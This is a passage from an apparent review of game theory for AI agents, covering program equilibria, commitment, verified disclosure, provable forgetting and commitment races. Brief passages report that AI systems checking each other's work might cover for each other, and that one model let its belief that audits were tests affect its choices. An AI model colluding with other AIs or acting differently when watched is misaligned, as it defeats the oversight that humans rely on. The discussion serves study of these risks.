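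The players must also settle on the same equilibrium before they submit their programs. Suppose the first driver submits the version in which the second swerves, and the second submits the version in which the first swerves. The texts differ, so both programs go straight as punishment, and the drivers crash and get −10 each. The punishment that would enforce an agreed outcome leads to the worst outcome when the drivers have not agreed on one. Access to each other's code therefore moves the equilibrium selection problem from the choice of actions to the choice of programs.

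Duclaux and colleagues offer some evidence about which equilibria would emerge. They simulated populations in which eight programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the more successful ones became more common. Nearly all populations ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was also an equilibrium. This is encouraging for games in which everyone prefers the same equilibrium, but it is weaker evidence about games like Chicken, in which players prefer different ones.

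### What simulation cannot achieve

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, asked whether programs that simulate each other can reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. With as few as three players, Oesterheld's program may run forever, because each program simulates two others, each of those simulates two more, and so on. When ε is 0.05, the process has only about a 5% chance of ending. A program could instead simulate one opponent picked at random, but if it sees that opponent defect, it may not be able to tell whether the defection was unprovoked or a punishment for another player.

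Cooper and colleagues' improved program uses a sequence of random numbers to set how many levels of simulation to run. It gives the programs it simulates a shortened sequence, so they run fewer levels and the process ends. If all the players' programs can read the same random sequence, this design can reach every outcome that gives each player strictly more than its minimum, including outcomes that require the players to coordinate their random choices.

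If each program has only its own random numbers, the programs cannot achieve some outcomes. In the paper's example, three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Any two pirates can prevent this by both hiring lawyers, which leaves everyone with 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. The other two programs each detect this in their simulations at most 3/4 of the time, independently of each other, so they both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then averages at least 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66.

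Cooper and colleagues prove that no program that learns about its opponents only by running them can sustain full cooperation in this game, provided that no program can punish others by running forever. Full cooperation becomes possible if the programs read each other's text, as Tennenholtz's does, or share a source of randomness. Separate random numbers are enough in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is one such game, because cooperating always adds one year to a player's own prison term and takes two years off the other player's.

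### When openness leads to defection

Critch and colleagues also examined CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Two copies of CUPOD both defect if their searches are long enough, even though CUPOD looks more generous than DUPOC and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. The reasoning is the same as for two FairBots, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". A proof that both will defect would cause both to defect, so a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches implies that such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

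Results like this are hard to predict. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, around 95% wrongly expected them to defect.

Two CUPODs do cooperate if their searches are very short, because neither finds proof that the other will defect. Their cooperation depends on knowing little about each other, so more thorough searches would end it. Critch and colleagues think the same could happen to human institutions. They advise any institution about to reveal its inner workings to first consider switching from rules like CUPOD's to rules like DUPOC's.

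They conjectured that when the two programs meet, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but could not prove it. Duclaux and colleagues proved it for their formal system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof about one program gives an equally long proof about the other, so the programs must choose opposite actions. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects. For long searches, the prison terms are as follows:

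| | Player 2 submits DUPOC | Player 2 submits CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 submits DUPOC | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
| Player 1 submits CUPOD | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |

A player choosing between these two programs does better with DUPOC whichever one the opponent submits.

Intuition can mislead even the people who design such programs. Critch and colleagues described a program that, as a form of self-defence, defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. They gave it as an easy exercise to show that this program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, given a long enough search, it defects against every opponent. In formal logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so a proof that the program will defect is also a proof that its cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. The program therefore defects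 if it can prove that it will defect, and Löb's theorem implies that it can prove this.

### How well neural networks fit the model

The model assumes that each program reads the exact code that will run, that the players submit their programs at the same time, and that nobody edits a program afterwards.

A neural network is a file of numbers, so checking whether two networks are identical is easy. But any further training breaks the match, and identical networks can still behave differently if their instructions or memories differ. Proving things about a network is much harder, and Cooper and colleagues think it may be impossible for a large one. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network's numbers as incomprehensible to other agents. It avoids the problem by having language models write and read ordinary source code that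 makes the decisions.

Critch and colleagues argue that their results do not depend on the rigidity of logic. If two programs each cooperate with 95% probability when they can prove that the other will cooperate at least that often, both cooperate at least 90% of the time. Critch and colleagues expect similar results for any system that can derive beliefs from other beliefs and reason about those derivations and the resources they require. This makes the results relevant to capable AI systems, but it doesn't show that any existing network reasons this way.

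Simulation suits neural networks best, since it only requires running them. But it has the same limits as any test on a copy. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player who learns about an opponent only through tests can be wrong about its behaviour in every situation outside the tests. They also prove that the program game has only the outcomes of the original game if players don't randomise over programs and each can always swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

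Partial information can be enough for cooperation if it reveals such swaps. Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments in which programs received only a signal about which of eight programs they faced, and cooperated if they were at least 80% confident that the other program merited cooperation. With one type of signal, full cooperation became possible once the signal removed 48% of the uncertainty, but at 47% every equilibrium was mutual defection. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact thresholds depend on these simple programs, so we can infer little from them about neural networks. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in the thresholds partly because cooperation between AI systems can be unwanted. If developers use AI systems to check each other's work, the systems may cooperate by covering for each other.

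The assumption that developers submit programs simultaneously is also unrealistic, because they release systems at different times. In Chicken, a developer who moves first could publish a program that always goes straight, which would work like throwing out the steering wheel. The model excludes this first-mover advantage.

The assumption that nobody edits a program afterwards may be the hardest to satisfy, because an owner can replace or retrain a network once the rival has committed (the undoing problem). If that happens, all three ways of cooperating fail, because the comparison, proof or simulation applied to a program that no longer makes the decision.

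## How an AI could prove its intentions and its private information

A player in a program game knows which program will decide for the other side and can study it. A real AI system would have to convince a suspicious rival that the program it reveals is the one that will decide, and that the rival can study it. It may have to prove both its intentions and its private information. In the example of shifting power, B attacked because A could not show that its later demands would be moderate. In the example of hidden costs, A risked war because B could not show whether fighting would cost it 10 or 30. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the other. Inspectors who have counted an army still don't know whether it will attack next year, and a government that cannot break a treaty can still lie about its army while negotiating the treaty.

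### Proving what one will do

Leskelä treats an agent as able to commit to the extent that others' expectations of its future behaviour match its own. Leskelä sorts the ways of achieving this into classes and proposes three tests, which no class clearly passes in full. First, a method should work for a wide range of commitments, not only those that circumstances make easy, as when someone lends a camera to a sibling they see every week. Second, it should work for more than one way of building AI, or at least for the way developers are likely to use. Third, it should take few enough resources to be worth using.

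Designs that both sides can read let agents check the widest range of promises. Two agents that understand each other's code and goals can check almost any promise, even one with complicated conditions, and could form an alliance by merging their goals. But readable designs need a compact and orderly structure, which present neural networks lack. Making a network readable also restricts its design, which could put its developer at a disadvantage in a competitive market. Developers might divide a system into modules that outsiders can inspect one at a time. Leskelä doubts that this would be enough, because the parts of a capable agent depend on one another and an agent could use a trustworthy module in an untrustworthy way.

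Even a readable agent may have altered its surroundings before the inspection. The inspector may also be less competent than the agent, in general or in one field, and so not know where to look. Hostile or unequal parties therefore have the greatest need for transparency but can rely on it least.

Leskelä's taxonomy also appeared as *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, and readers of that version were more hopeful. One expected advanced systems to be able to verify each other's networks, because examining a network may be easier than hiding intentions in it. Another suggested that agents who cannot interpret each other could run each other in invented situations, such as one that offers a chance to betray a partner. Such evidence has become weaker for current models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the weakening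 of several properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour, partly by reading a model's written reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts its model Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice.

Agents that cannot read each other could jointly build a far more powerful system to read them all. This arbitrator would check whether commitments were sincere and would not punish anyone, so agents that disagree about what the rules should be might still accept it. Building it together would let them make sure that none of them had biased it. In principle, it could check any commitment by an agent of any design, but nobody knows how much more capable it would have to be. Leskelä notes that no human can predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot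 of its brain, and that years of work had failed to explain most of what the 302 neurons of a small worm do. One reader thought the worm was a poor comparison because biologists have a map of its connections but not their strengths, whereas an arbitrator would have all the numbers in an agent's neural network.

The arbitrator's main weakness is the amount of resources it would need. It would have to keep growing as the agents improved, and they would have to supply those resources from what they gained through their agreements. Leskelä suggests that the agents might need it only early on, until they had made most of the valuable commitments. Another reader asked whether building it would amount to creating a single dominant power.

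Networks of partial trust would take fewer resources. Suppose A and B trust each other because they share many components, and B and C trust each other because of past dealings. A and C can then make agreements through B. Go-betweens like B could expect a share of the gains in return, and the Myerson value, a standard formula for dividing a coalition's gains, gives more to members who connect the others. Such a network doesn't depend on one kind of AI, but its range depends on which links of trust exist, and there may be few between systems that rival developers trained separately and in secret.

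Automated mechanisms put a commitment into something simple, so that other parties don't have to read the agent's mind. A company can make an investment that it cannot reverse, and an army can mobilise troops that would be too costly to recall. The Soviet system for automatic nuclear retaliation is a more extreme case. These devices can be cheap and work for any kind of agent, but a simple trigger cannot represent a complex contract or adapt to events that its builders did not foresee. Leskelä points out that details such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken launches of nuclear weapons. A clever agent may also have arranged for the device to fail.

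An owner can also appoint a representative with different incentives. A manager whose only task is to keep a company in its market will fight off a new competitor even when this reduces profits, and competitors who know this may stay away. But appointing an AI representative proves little if it is as opaque as its owner. Leskelä suggests training one for a single negotiation while the other side watches, though carrying out the resulting deal would probably require a more capable agent. A good reputation is limited evidence of honest intentions, because an agent that plans to cheat when the stakes are high has good reason to be honest while they are low.

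Most of these methods require work from the party that the commitment is meant to influence. Someone offered a valuable promise has a reason to do that work, while the target of a threat would rather not know whether it is credible. Leskelä therefore expects promises to be easier to prove than threats, and notes that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract for killing the hostages. If this is right, it limits Hammond and colleagues' concern that whatever makes promises credible also makes threats credible. Automated devices are the exception, because they suit crude threats better than detailed contracts and a target may be unable to ignore them.

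An AI can also use a truthful proof of its intentions to influence another player's choice, by selecting what to reveal. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), player A judges each move by the worst result that could follow. Without a commitment from B, A moves right and B gets 2. If B truthfully commits to one of its two possible replies to a left move, A no longer has to fear the other reply, so it moves left and B gets 3.

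### Why bluffing defeats honest bargaining

An agent whose promises are perfectly credible may still have no way to prove what it knows. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, the economist Roger Myerson's Nobel lecture (2007), uses a small example to show the losses that result. A seller owns an object that is worth $0 to them if they are eager to sell and $80 if they are reluctant. It is worth $100 to the only buyer if the buyer is eager and $20 if the buyer is reluctant. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. Both sides can gain from a sale unless both are reluctant.

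Suppose a mediator asks each side for its value and sets the price halfway between them.

| | Buyer reports $20 | Buyer reports $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller reports $80 | no sale | $90 |
| Seller reports $0 | $10 | $50 |

If the buyer is honest, an eager seller who is also honest gets $10 half the time and $50 half the time, an average of $30. If the same seller claims a value of $80, he gets $90 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $45. He therefore earns more by bluffing, as does an eager buyer facing an honest seller. In one equilibrium, each eager trader bluffs 60% of the time. They average $18 instead of the $30 they would get if both sides were honest, and just over half of the worthwhile sales never happen.

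The mediator can discourage bluffing only by making it risky. When one side reports being eager and the other reluctant, let the sale go ahead with probability *q* and give the eager side a profit of *y*. An eager trader then prefers honesty if

0.5*qy* + 0.5 × 50 ≥ 0.5*q*(100 − *y*), which means *q* ≤ 25 / (50 − *y*).

A reluctant buyer will not pay more than $20, so the profit *y* cannot exceed 20 and *q* can be at most 5/6. The mediator must cancel one in six of these sales, although both sides could have gained from them. This happens in one meeting out of twelve.

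By the revelation principle, no bargaining procedure can do better than mediation in which the parties report honestly. If the parties would lie in an equilibrium of some other procedure, a mediator could ask for their true values, work out the lies they would have told, and carry out the outcome those lies would have produced. Nobody would gain by lying to this mediator, so the limits on honest mediation apply to every procedure.

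Who owns the object can also matter. If the trader whose value is $20 or $100 owned it, a fixed price of $50 would produce every worthwhile sale. But changing the owner doesn't solve the problem when the two values are independent and can lie anywhere in two overlapping ranges. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure then completes every worthwhile sale if neither side has to trade and no outsider subsidises the sale.

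The obstacle comes from the parties' incentives, so faster or smarter bargainers face it too. AI systems could overcome it if they could prove their values instead of stating them.

### When silence gives the secret away

When a party can prove its private information, it may reveal that information even if nobody forces it to. Suppose a machine is worth 10, 20 or 30 to a buyer, with equal probability. Only the seller knows which, and the buyer pays the average value of the machines it might be getting. If no seller offers proof, every machine sells for 20, so the seller of a machine worth 30 proves its value. A machine without proof must then be worth 10 or 20 and sells for 15, so the seller of a machine worth 20 offers proof too. Only the seller of a machine worth 10 stays silent, and the buyer can infer the machine's value from that silence. Economists call this process unravelling. In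 Miller and colleagues' castle example, the attacker learned in the same way from an honest defender's silence that the castle was weak.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, 2023) reviews the conditions under which unravelling stops early. One is that proof costs money. If it costs 6, the seller of the machine worth 20 would keep only 14 after proving its quality, so they stay silent and accept 15. Another is that the buyer isn't sure whether the seller has any proof to offer, since a silent seller may then have a good machine but no way to prove it.

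A more serious obstacle in bargaining is that the informed side may not want to be fully understood, because the other side would use the knowledge to leave it with the bare minimum. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies such cases. In the example of hidden war costs, if B proves that its cost is 10, A demands 60 and B gets 40, the same as it would get from fighting. B gains nothing from the proof, so its silence need not mean that its cost is 30, and A may go on risking war. The paper also finds that, in some equilibria, a party with evidence to disclose does worse than it would with none.

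### Disclosing only to committed partners

Proving one fact can also reveal others. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt a model of war in which one country doesn't know whether the other's army is weak or strong. The other country also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors sent to judge its army would discover that location too.

Suppose the territory is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. There is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong. It would win a war 70% of the time if strong and 30% of the time if weak, so war is worth 60 to it if strong and 20 if weak. Country 1 makes a single offer. Offering 60 would always secure peace and leave country 1 with 40, but offering 20 would leave it with 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 on average. Country 1 therefore offers 20, and the two countries fight if country 2 is strong.

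A strong country 2 could avoid this war by letting inspectors in, but the inspection would reveal its weak point. Suppose country 1 would gain 10 and country 2 would lose 15 from a surprise attack on the weak point, while country 1 would lose 15 if it attacked the wrong place. Country 1 would attack only if it knew the location. After an inspection, a strong country 2 would receive an offer of 60 and then lose 15 in the attack, leaving it with 45. Fighting would give it 60, so it keeps the inspectors out.

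DiGiovanni and Clifton make disclosure conditional as well. Each player submits a device that examines the other players' devices, then selects the player's action and which others receive that player's private information. Country 2's device could be set to admit inspectors only if country 1's device rules out the surprise attack and offers 70 to a strong opponent. A strong country 2 then gets 70 instead of 60. Country 1 averages 70 (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30) instead of 68, and there is no war.

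Their general theorem is that such devices can sustain an outcome in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. First, some joint plan of action must be able to produce the outcome. Second, each player, knowing its own private information, must expect at least as much from the outcome as it could secure while the others punished it as harshly as possible and hid their own private information from it. Efficient outcomes, which allow no Pareto improvement, can meet both conditions.

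The theorem drops the requirement that nobody should gain from a false report, which limited Myerson's mediator. If the seller and buyer use matching devices, both reveal their true values and trade at the halfway price whenever a sale is worthwhile. A trader with any other device learns nothing and gets no sale. An eager trader gains $30 on average and a reluctant one $5, so both do better than they would without a sale.

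The devices need to combine commitment with verified disclosure. Françoise Forges earlier studied players who could make conditional commitments but could not prove their private information, and the possibility of bluffing still ruled out some efficient outcomes. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes studied devices that disclose to everyone. With these devices, a player has already revealed its private information when a rival deviates, so it can punish the rival less effectively.

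Efficiency can also fail if a player cannot check that the other's device will govern the other's behaviour, or if devices from different developers do not recognise each other. Even without these problems, the theorem permits many outcomes, so two players may insist on different divisions of the gains, each arguably fair. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that no current institution or AI system is transparent enough or can commit firmly enough, and offer the model as an ideal to work towards.

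They also replaced the exact matching of devices with a program that simulates its counterparts, extending Oesterheld's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a small probability ε, the program discloses and cooperates without waiting for the simulations, which leaves it slightly exploitable. When ε is 1%, a player can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game by deviating.

An agent's code may contain secrets it wants to protect, so letting others read the code could reveal them. Developers could try to separate the code for the agent's strategy from its private information. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box that lets the copies read everything but prevents them from acting outside it. The copies would report only what the agents' devices had agreed to share, and the box would delete its contents if any copy tried to send out more.

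### Inspecting and forgetting

In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) develop memory deletion as a bargaining tool. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and leaves proof that it has done so. No such pill exists for people, but an AI agent can read a secret in a separate session that its operator then destroys.

The main example of provable forgetting addresses a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer will not pay for information without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. To solve this, the buyer deposits the money with a third party and then inspects the information. If the buyer is satisfied, it keeps the information and the seller gets the money. Otherwise, the buyer gets the money back, but only after provably forgetting what it saw. The seller may also have to forget the information so that it cannot sell it again.

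The same method could help prevent wars. Each country sends a general to inspect the other's weapons and plans, the two negotiate over the likely result of a war, and then they forget the details. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, country 1's inspector could report that country 2's army is strong but forget where its weak point is. Country 2 would not need country 1 to promise not to attack, because country 1 would not know where to attack. Some information would still escape. For example, if country 1 refuses to settle after an inspection, country 2 can draw conclusions from the refusal.

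An agent can benefit from forgetting. Schlegel and Sun describe a shopkeeper who sells to the same customer on two days, without knowing where between 0 and 1 the customer values the product. A shopkeeper who remembers the first day will raise the price after a sale. The customer foresees this and is less willing to buy on the first day, so the shopkeeper earns 0.45 on average, compared with 0.5 for one who provably forgets and charges 0.5 each day.

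Forgetting can also serve as a hard bargaining tactic. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a carpet seller asks $10,000, a buyer offers $4,000, and each tries to outlast the other by appearing stubborn. If the buyer visibly keeps forgetting how long they have been haggling, the seller's stubbornness has no effect, and the seller gives in in the equilibrium they construct. Only the buyer has the pill in this example. If both hagglers forgot, neither might be able to back down, like two drivers in Chicken without steering wheels.

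### What hardware and cryptography can guarantee

An AI agent's promise to forget is worth little if its operator can keep a hidden copy. Schlegel and Sun rely mainly on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer chip that are meant to stop anyone outside, even the computer's owner, from reading or altering the code and data inside. Through remote attestation, the chip can also send a remote party cryptographic proof of which code it is running. A counterpart could use this to confirm that an agent will process a secret, report one answer and delete the rest. Intel, AMD and Arm all make such hardware, and Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which protection on Nvidia's AI chips reduced performance by no more than 7%.

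A stricter version is the one-time program, which runs only once and then destroys its secrets. Quantum mechanics makes such programs possible in theory, but practical versions depend on the same protected hardware. Researchers have extracted secrets from this hardware by timing memory operations, exploiting instructions that a processor carries out in advance, and observing which parts of memory a program uses. Careful programming makes some of these attacks harder.

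Remote attestation also helps an AI prove its intentions, because it can show that the network a rival inspected is the one now running. It doesn't show what that network will do in a new situation or stop the owner from switching the machine off and using another. One reader of Leskelä's post suggested that an agent could bind itself to a particular network through a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls.

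Cryptography offers some guarantees that don't depend on special chips. In a commitment scheme, as *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) defines it, a sender first sends a scrambled message that fixes a choice without revealing it. Later the sender reveals the choice, and the receiver can verify that it has not changed. Two developers could use such a scheme to fix their programs before either sees the other's, which would remove the advantage of moving second. But the scheme is much weaker than a commitment in the bargaining sense, because it proves only that the message is unchanged. The message could still be false, or the sender could fail to act on it. DiGiovanni and Clifton also mention secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. A buyer and seller could use it to learn whether a sale is worthwhile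 and nothing else, but both could still bluff without some check on the inputs.

These methods are only as strong as the mathematics behind them. *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods on which internet security partly depends. Such discoveries could undermine provable forgetting even after the inspecting agent has kept its promise and deleted everything, because someone who recorded the encrypted secret on its way to the agent could decode it years later.

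## Early and incompatible commitments

An AI system that could bind itself, and prove it, would still have to choose when to do so. In a commitment race, each side gains by committing before the other, so both commit too early, like two drivers in Chicken who both throw out their steering wheels. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems could get caught in such races, with disastrous results.

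### The pressure to commit first

The argument concerns agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences, which Kokotajlo calls consequentialists. Such an agent doesn't care how its present options came about. If a rival has already committed to taking 80 of a prize of 100 and will fight over anything less, the agent takes the remaining 20 rather than fight. Kokotajlo therefore calls these agents cowards. They are also bullies, because the same reasoning leads them to threaten anyone they expect to give in. Concern for reputation usually restrains both habits. Even a consequentialist child will refuse to hand over lunch money if paying once would invite more bullying. But reputation may not be enough when the stakes are very high.

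The first agent to commit can largely dictate what the second one does. The order depends on what each agent knows about the other's commitment when it makes its own, rather than on which commits earlier in time. An agent that works out what its rival will demand is in much the same position as one that has read the demand, so thinking about the rival can weaken an agent's bargaining position. Both agents would benefit if both learned more before binding themselves, but each does better by committing while it still knows little. Kokotajlo therefore argues that even an advanced AI might make a foolish commitment, because it might commit before it was wise enough to see the problem.

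Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo argues that they may not be as rare among AI systems, because an AI could make a drastic commitment by altering its code, others would find that commitment easier to believe, and reputation might restrain AI systems less. He describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have bound herself to the threat. The point about altering code depends on a solution to the undoing problem, which present systems don't have.

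### Two definitions of bullying

Agents can also come into conflict because of commitments they meant as self-defence. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and fight an all-out war.

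Both solutions are formulas for dividing the gains from an agreement. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose two AIs, A and B, must divide 100 hours of computing time and get nothing if they disagree. A can use all 100 hours, but B can use only 50.

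| Solution | A's hours | B's hours | Product | Share of A's maximum | Share of B's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 50% | 100% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 | 67% | 67% |

If B could use all 100 hours, both formulas would give an even split. B's limit rules out only outcomes that the Nash solution would not have chosen, so the Nash solution is still an even split. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now gives B less, because the most that B could gain has fallen. Each formula follows from a short list of reasonable principles, and the lists differ in only one principle, so neither AI has made an obvious mistake. But if A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, A will punish B for claiming 50 hours, and B will punish A for claiming 66.7.

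### A model of locking in

A small model shows how the risk of conflict depends on the size of the demands. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience. Two sides dispute a prize of 100, and each either locks in a high demand or waits, without seeing what the other does. If both wait, they split the prize evenly. If one locks, it gets its demand and the other gets the rest. If both lock, they fight and get nothing. With demands of 80, the payoffs are:

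| | B waits | B locks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| A locks | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

This is a form of Chicken. Besides the two equilibria in which one side locks and the other waits, there is one in which both lock with the same probability *q*, which makes locking and waiting equally good. For a demand of *D*,

(1 − *q*)*D* = (1 − *q*) × 50 + *q*(100 − *D*), so *q* = (*D* − 50) / 50.

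| Demand | Chance that each side locks | Chance of conflict | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |

A higher demand makes locking more profitable when it works and leaves less for a side that waits while the other locks. Both effects encourage locking, so conflict becomes nine times as likely.

The model fixes the demand in advance, but in practice each side would choose its own. The economist Harry Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, studies a similar game in which locking has a small cost, and shows that in a single round players never commit to less than the whole prize. To see why, compare always locking in 60 with locking in the full 100 with probability 0.6 and waiting otherwise. Against a side that waits, the second plan brings 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80 on average, and the first only 60. Against a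 side that has locked in more than half, the first plan brings nothing, while the second does no worse and incurs the cost of locking less often.

Pei's game also suggests that lowering the cost of commitment can be harmful. With a prize of 100, in the equilibrium where both sides randomise, cutting the cost of locking from 10 to 1 raises each side's chance of locking from 80% to 98% and the chance of a fight from 64% to 96%. Each side's average payoff falls from 10 to 1. An AI that can bind itself by editing a file would be closer to the low-cost case.

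Repeated bargaining can produce better results. In Pei's model, each division of the prize becomes the default for the next round. Pei finds equilibria in which patient players with low commitment costs commit to exactly half in almost every round. They can't do so every time, because if both always committed to half, one could save the cost by waiting, and the other would then be tempted to demand everything and set a precedent. So each player keeps a small chance of waiting and a small chance of demanding everything. However, each commitment in this model lasts for one round, and a clash destroys only that round's prize. Kokotajlo's two AIs bound themselves permanently, so they would have no later rounds in which to do better.

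### Why a revocable demand need not help

As a safeguard, A could make its demand revocable, demanding 80 but withdrawing if B has also locked in 80. But if B can see this, B can lock in 80 without risk, leaving A with 20. A would do better with a firm demand if it expected B to withdraw. If two revocable demands lead to an even split, the choice between a firm demand and a revocable one has the same payoffs as the choice between locking and waiting. With demands of 80, each side again chooses the firm demand 60% of the time, so they fight in 36% of cases.

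The same problem affects programs that read each other. In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni (2026) imagines that Bob can look up Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own. Looking would let him avoid a clash. But Alice can include a clause that demands more if he looked, since someone who looks first is probably willing to adapt. If she can't write such a clause, she can watch the server and lock in a high demand once he has looked. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without looking.

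He could instead commit to a program that lowers its demand whenever the two programs' demands clash. Alice's program can check for that feature too, and demand more when it finds it. DiGiovanni concludes that the ability to make conditional commitments doesn't by itself prevent conflict, not that conflict is inevitable. The argument depends on the other side gaining from the concession, so it doesn't necessarily apply to safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were.

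### What happens before the bargaining

In a program game, both players submit finished programs at the same time. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, drops this assumption and divides the interaction into two phases. In the pre-bargaining phase, each agent can limit its later choices, find out what the other has committed to, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. This phase ends when both agents know which single program each has committed to. In the bargaining phase, the agents credibly report their demands and what they will do if they fail to agree. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each carries out its fallback, such as fighting or leaving the resource alone.

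An agent can make a partial commitment instead of choosing its whole program at once. For example, it can hand its later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. Another option is to write strong norms of impartial bargaining into a model specification, a document that sets out how an AI should behave, and let outsiders audit it. Partial commitments could make a race less dangerous because an agent could secure some protection early and decide the rest once it knew more.

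Agents can also open or close the information channels through which they learn of each other's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet make it credible. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a high demand, but only if he expects it to influence her. She can try to show him that it won't by closing her channel. This is like putting on a blindfold in Chicken so that the other driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. It is risky because Bob may close his channel too.

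The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. It also includes only two agents at a time, so it leaves out reputation, which Kokotajlo thinks restrains people in ordinary life. Conflict in this model comes only from the incentive to commit without knowing the other side's demand.

### Beliefs instead of equilibrium

DiGiovanni's model also does not assume that the agents will reach a Nash equilibrium. This assumption makes a large difference in the locking example. With demands of 80, the risk of conflict is 36% if each side knows the other will lock 60% of the time. If each expects the other to lock only 30% of the time, locking seems to be worth 56 (0.7 × 80) and waiting 41 (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20), so both lock and conflict is certain. If each expects 70%, locking seems to be worth 24 (0.3 × 80) and waiting 29 (0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20),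 so both wait and get 50.

DiGiovanni disputes a common defence of equilibrium predictions among game theorists, that rational players will come to understand each other. In this kind of bargain, an agent may not want to understand its rival before committing, since a rival that knows the agent has looked can demand more. Past behaviour is also limited evidence, because it may come from disputes with lower stakes and the rival may have changed its beliefs about others since then. An agent could try to predict its rival by asking what it would do itself, but this works only between agents that reason in closely similar ways, and there may be several clusters of such agents. People also don't reliably behave as equilibrium models predict, even in simple games.

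These are good reasons not to expect equilibrium in a single dispute with very high stakes and no precedent. But without assuming equilibrium, theorists can't make definite predictions. DiGiovanni suggests they ask instead which beliefs AI bargainers could plausibly hold and what each would then do, though he accepts that this is hard. The loss may be smaller than it seems, because Tennenholtz's theorem had already shown that program games can have so many equilibria that assuming equilibrium predicts little.

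### Would rational agents find another way?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races trap only agents who respond foolishly to an apparently committed opponent. Suppose someone demands $6 out of $10 and will leave both sides with nothing if refused. Yudkowsky, who considers $5 fair, would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other side then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so it would have done better to ask for $5. Committing earlier doesn't help, because the response depends only on the size of the demand. An agent like this is not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, since it sometimes gives up $4 for nothing, so the disagreement is partly about what kind of agents people will build.

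The policy stops others from profiting by making unfair demands, but DiGiovanni (2023) points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that it prevents conflict only if nearly all capable agents coordinate on it, or if the other side chooses whichever demand serves it best given the policy. The other side may refuse to adapt, for the same reason that the fair agent refuses to adapt to unfair demands. Suppose a rival is firmly committed to demanding 60 of a prize of 100. The fair agent refuses slightly more than one time in six, and averages about 33 instead of the 40 it would get by always accepting. Against a firm demand of 80, it refuses about three times in eight and averages 12.5 instead of 20.

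Yudkowsky has also proposed a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to compromise. When the other side rejects its preferred outcome, an agent offers a series of alternatives, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. In his example, the payoffs go from 100 each to 98 and 99, then to 96 and 98. Neither side gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness, and unless their ideas are far apart, they settle on an outcome that is wasteful but better than fighting.

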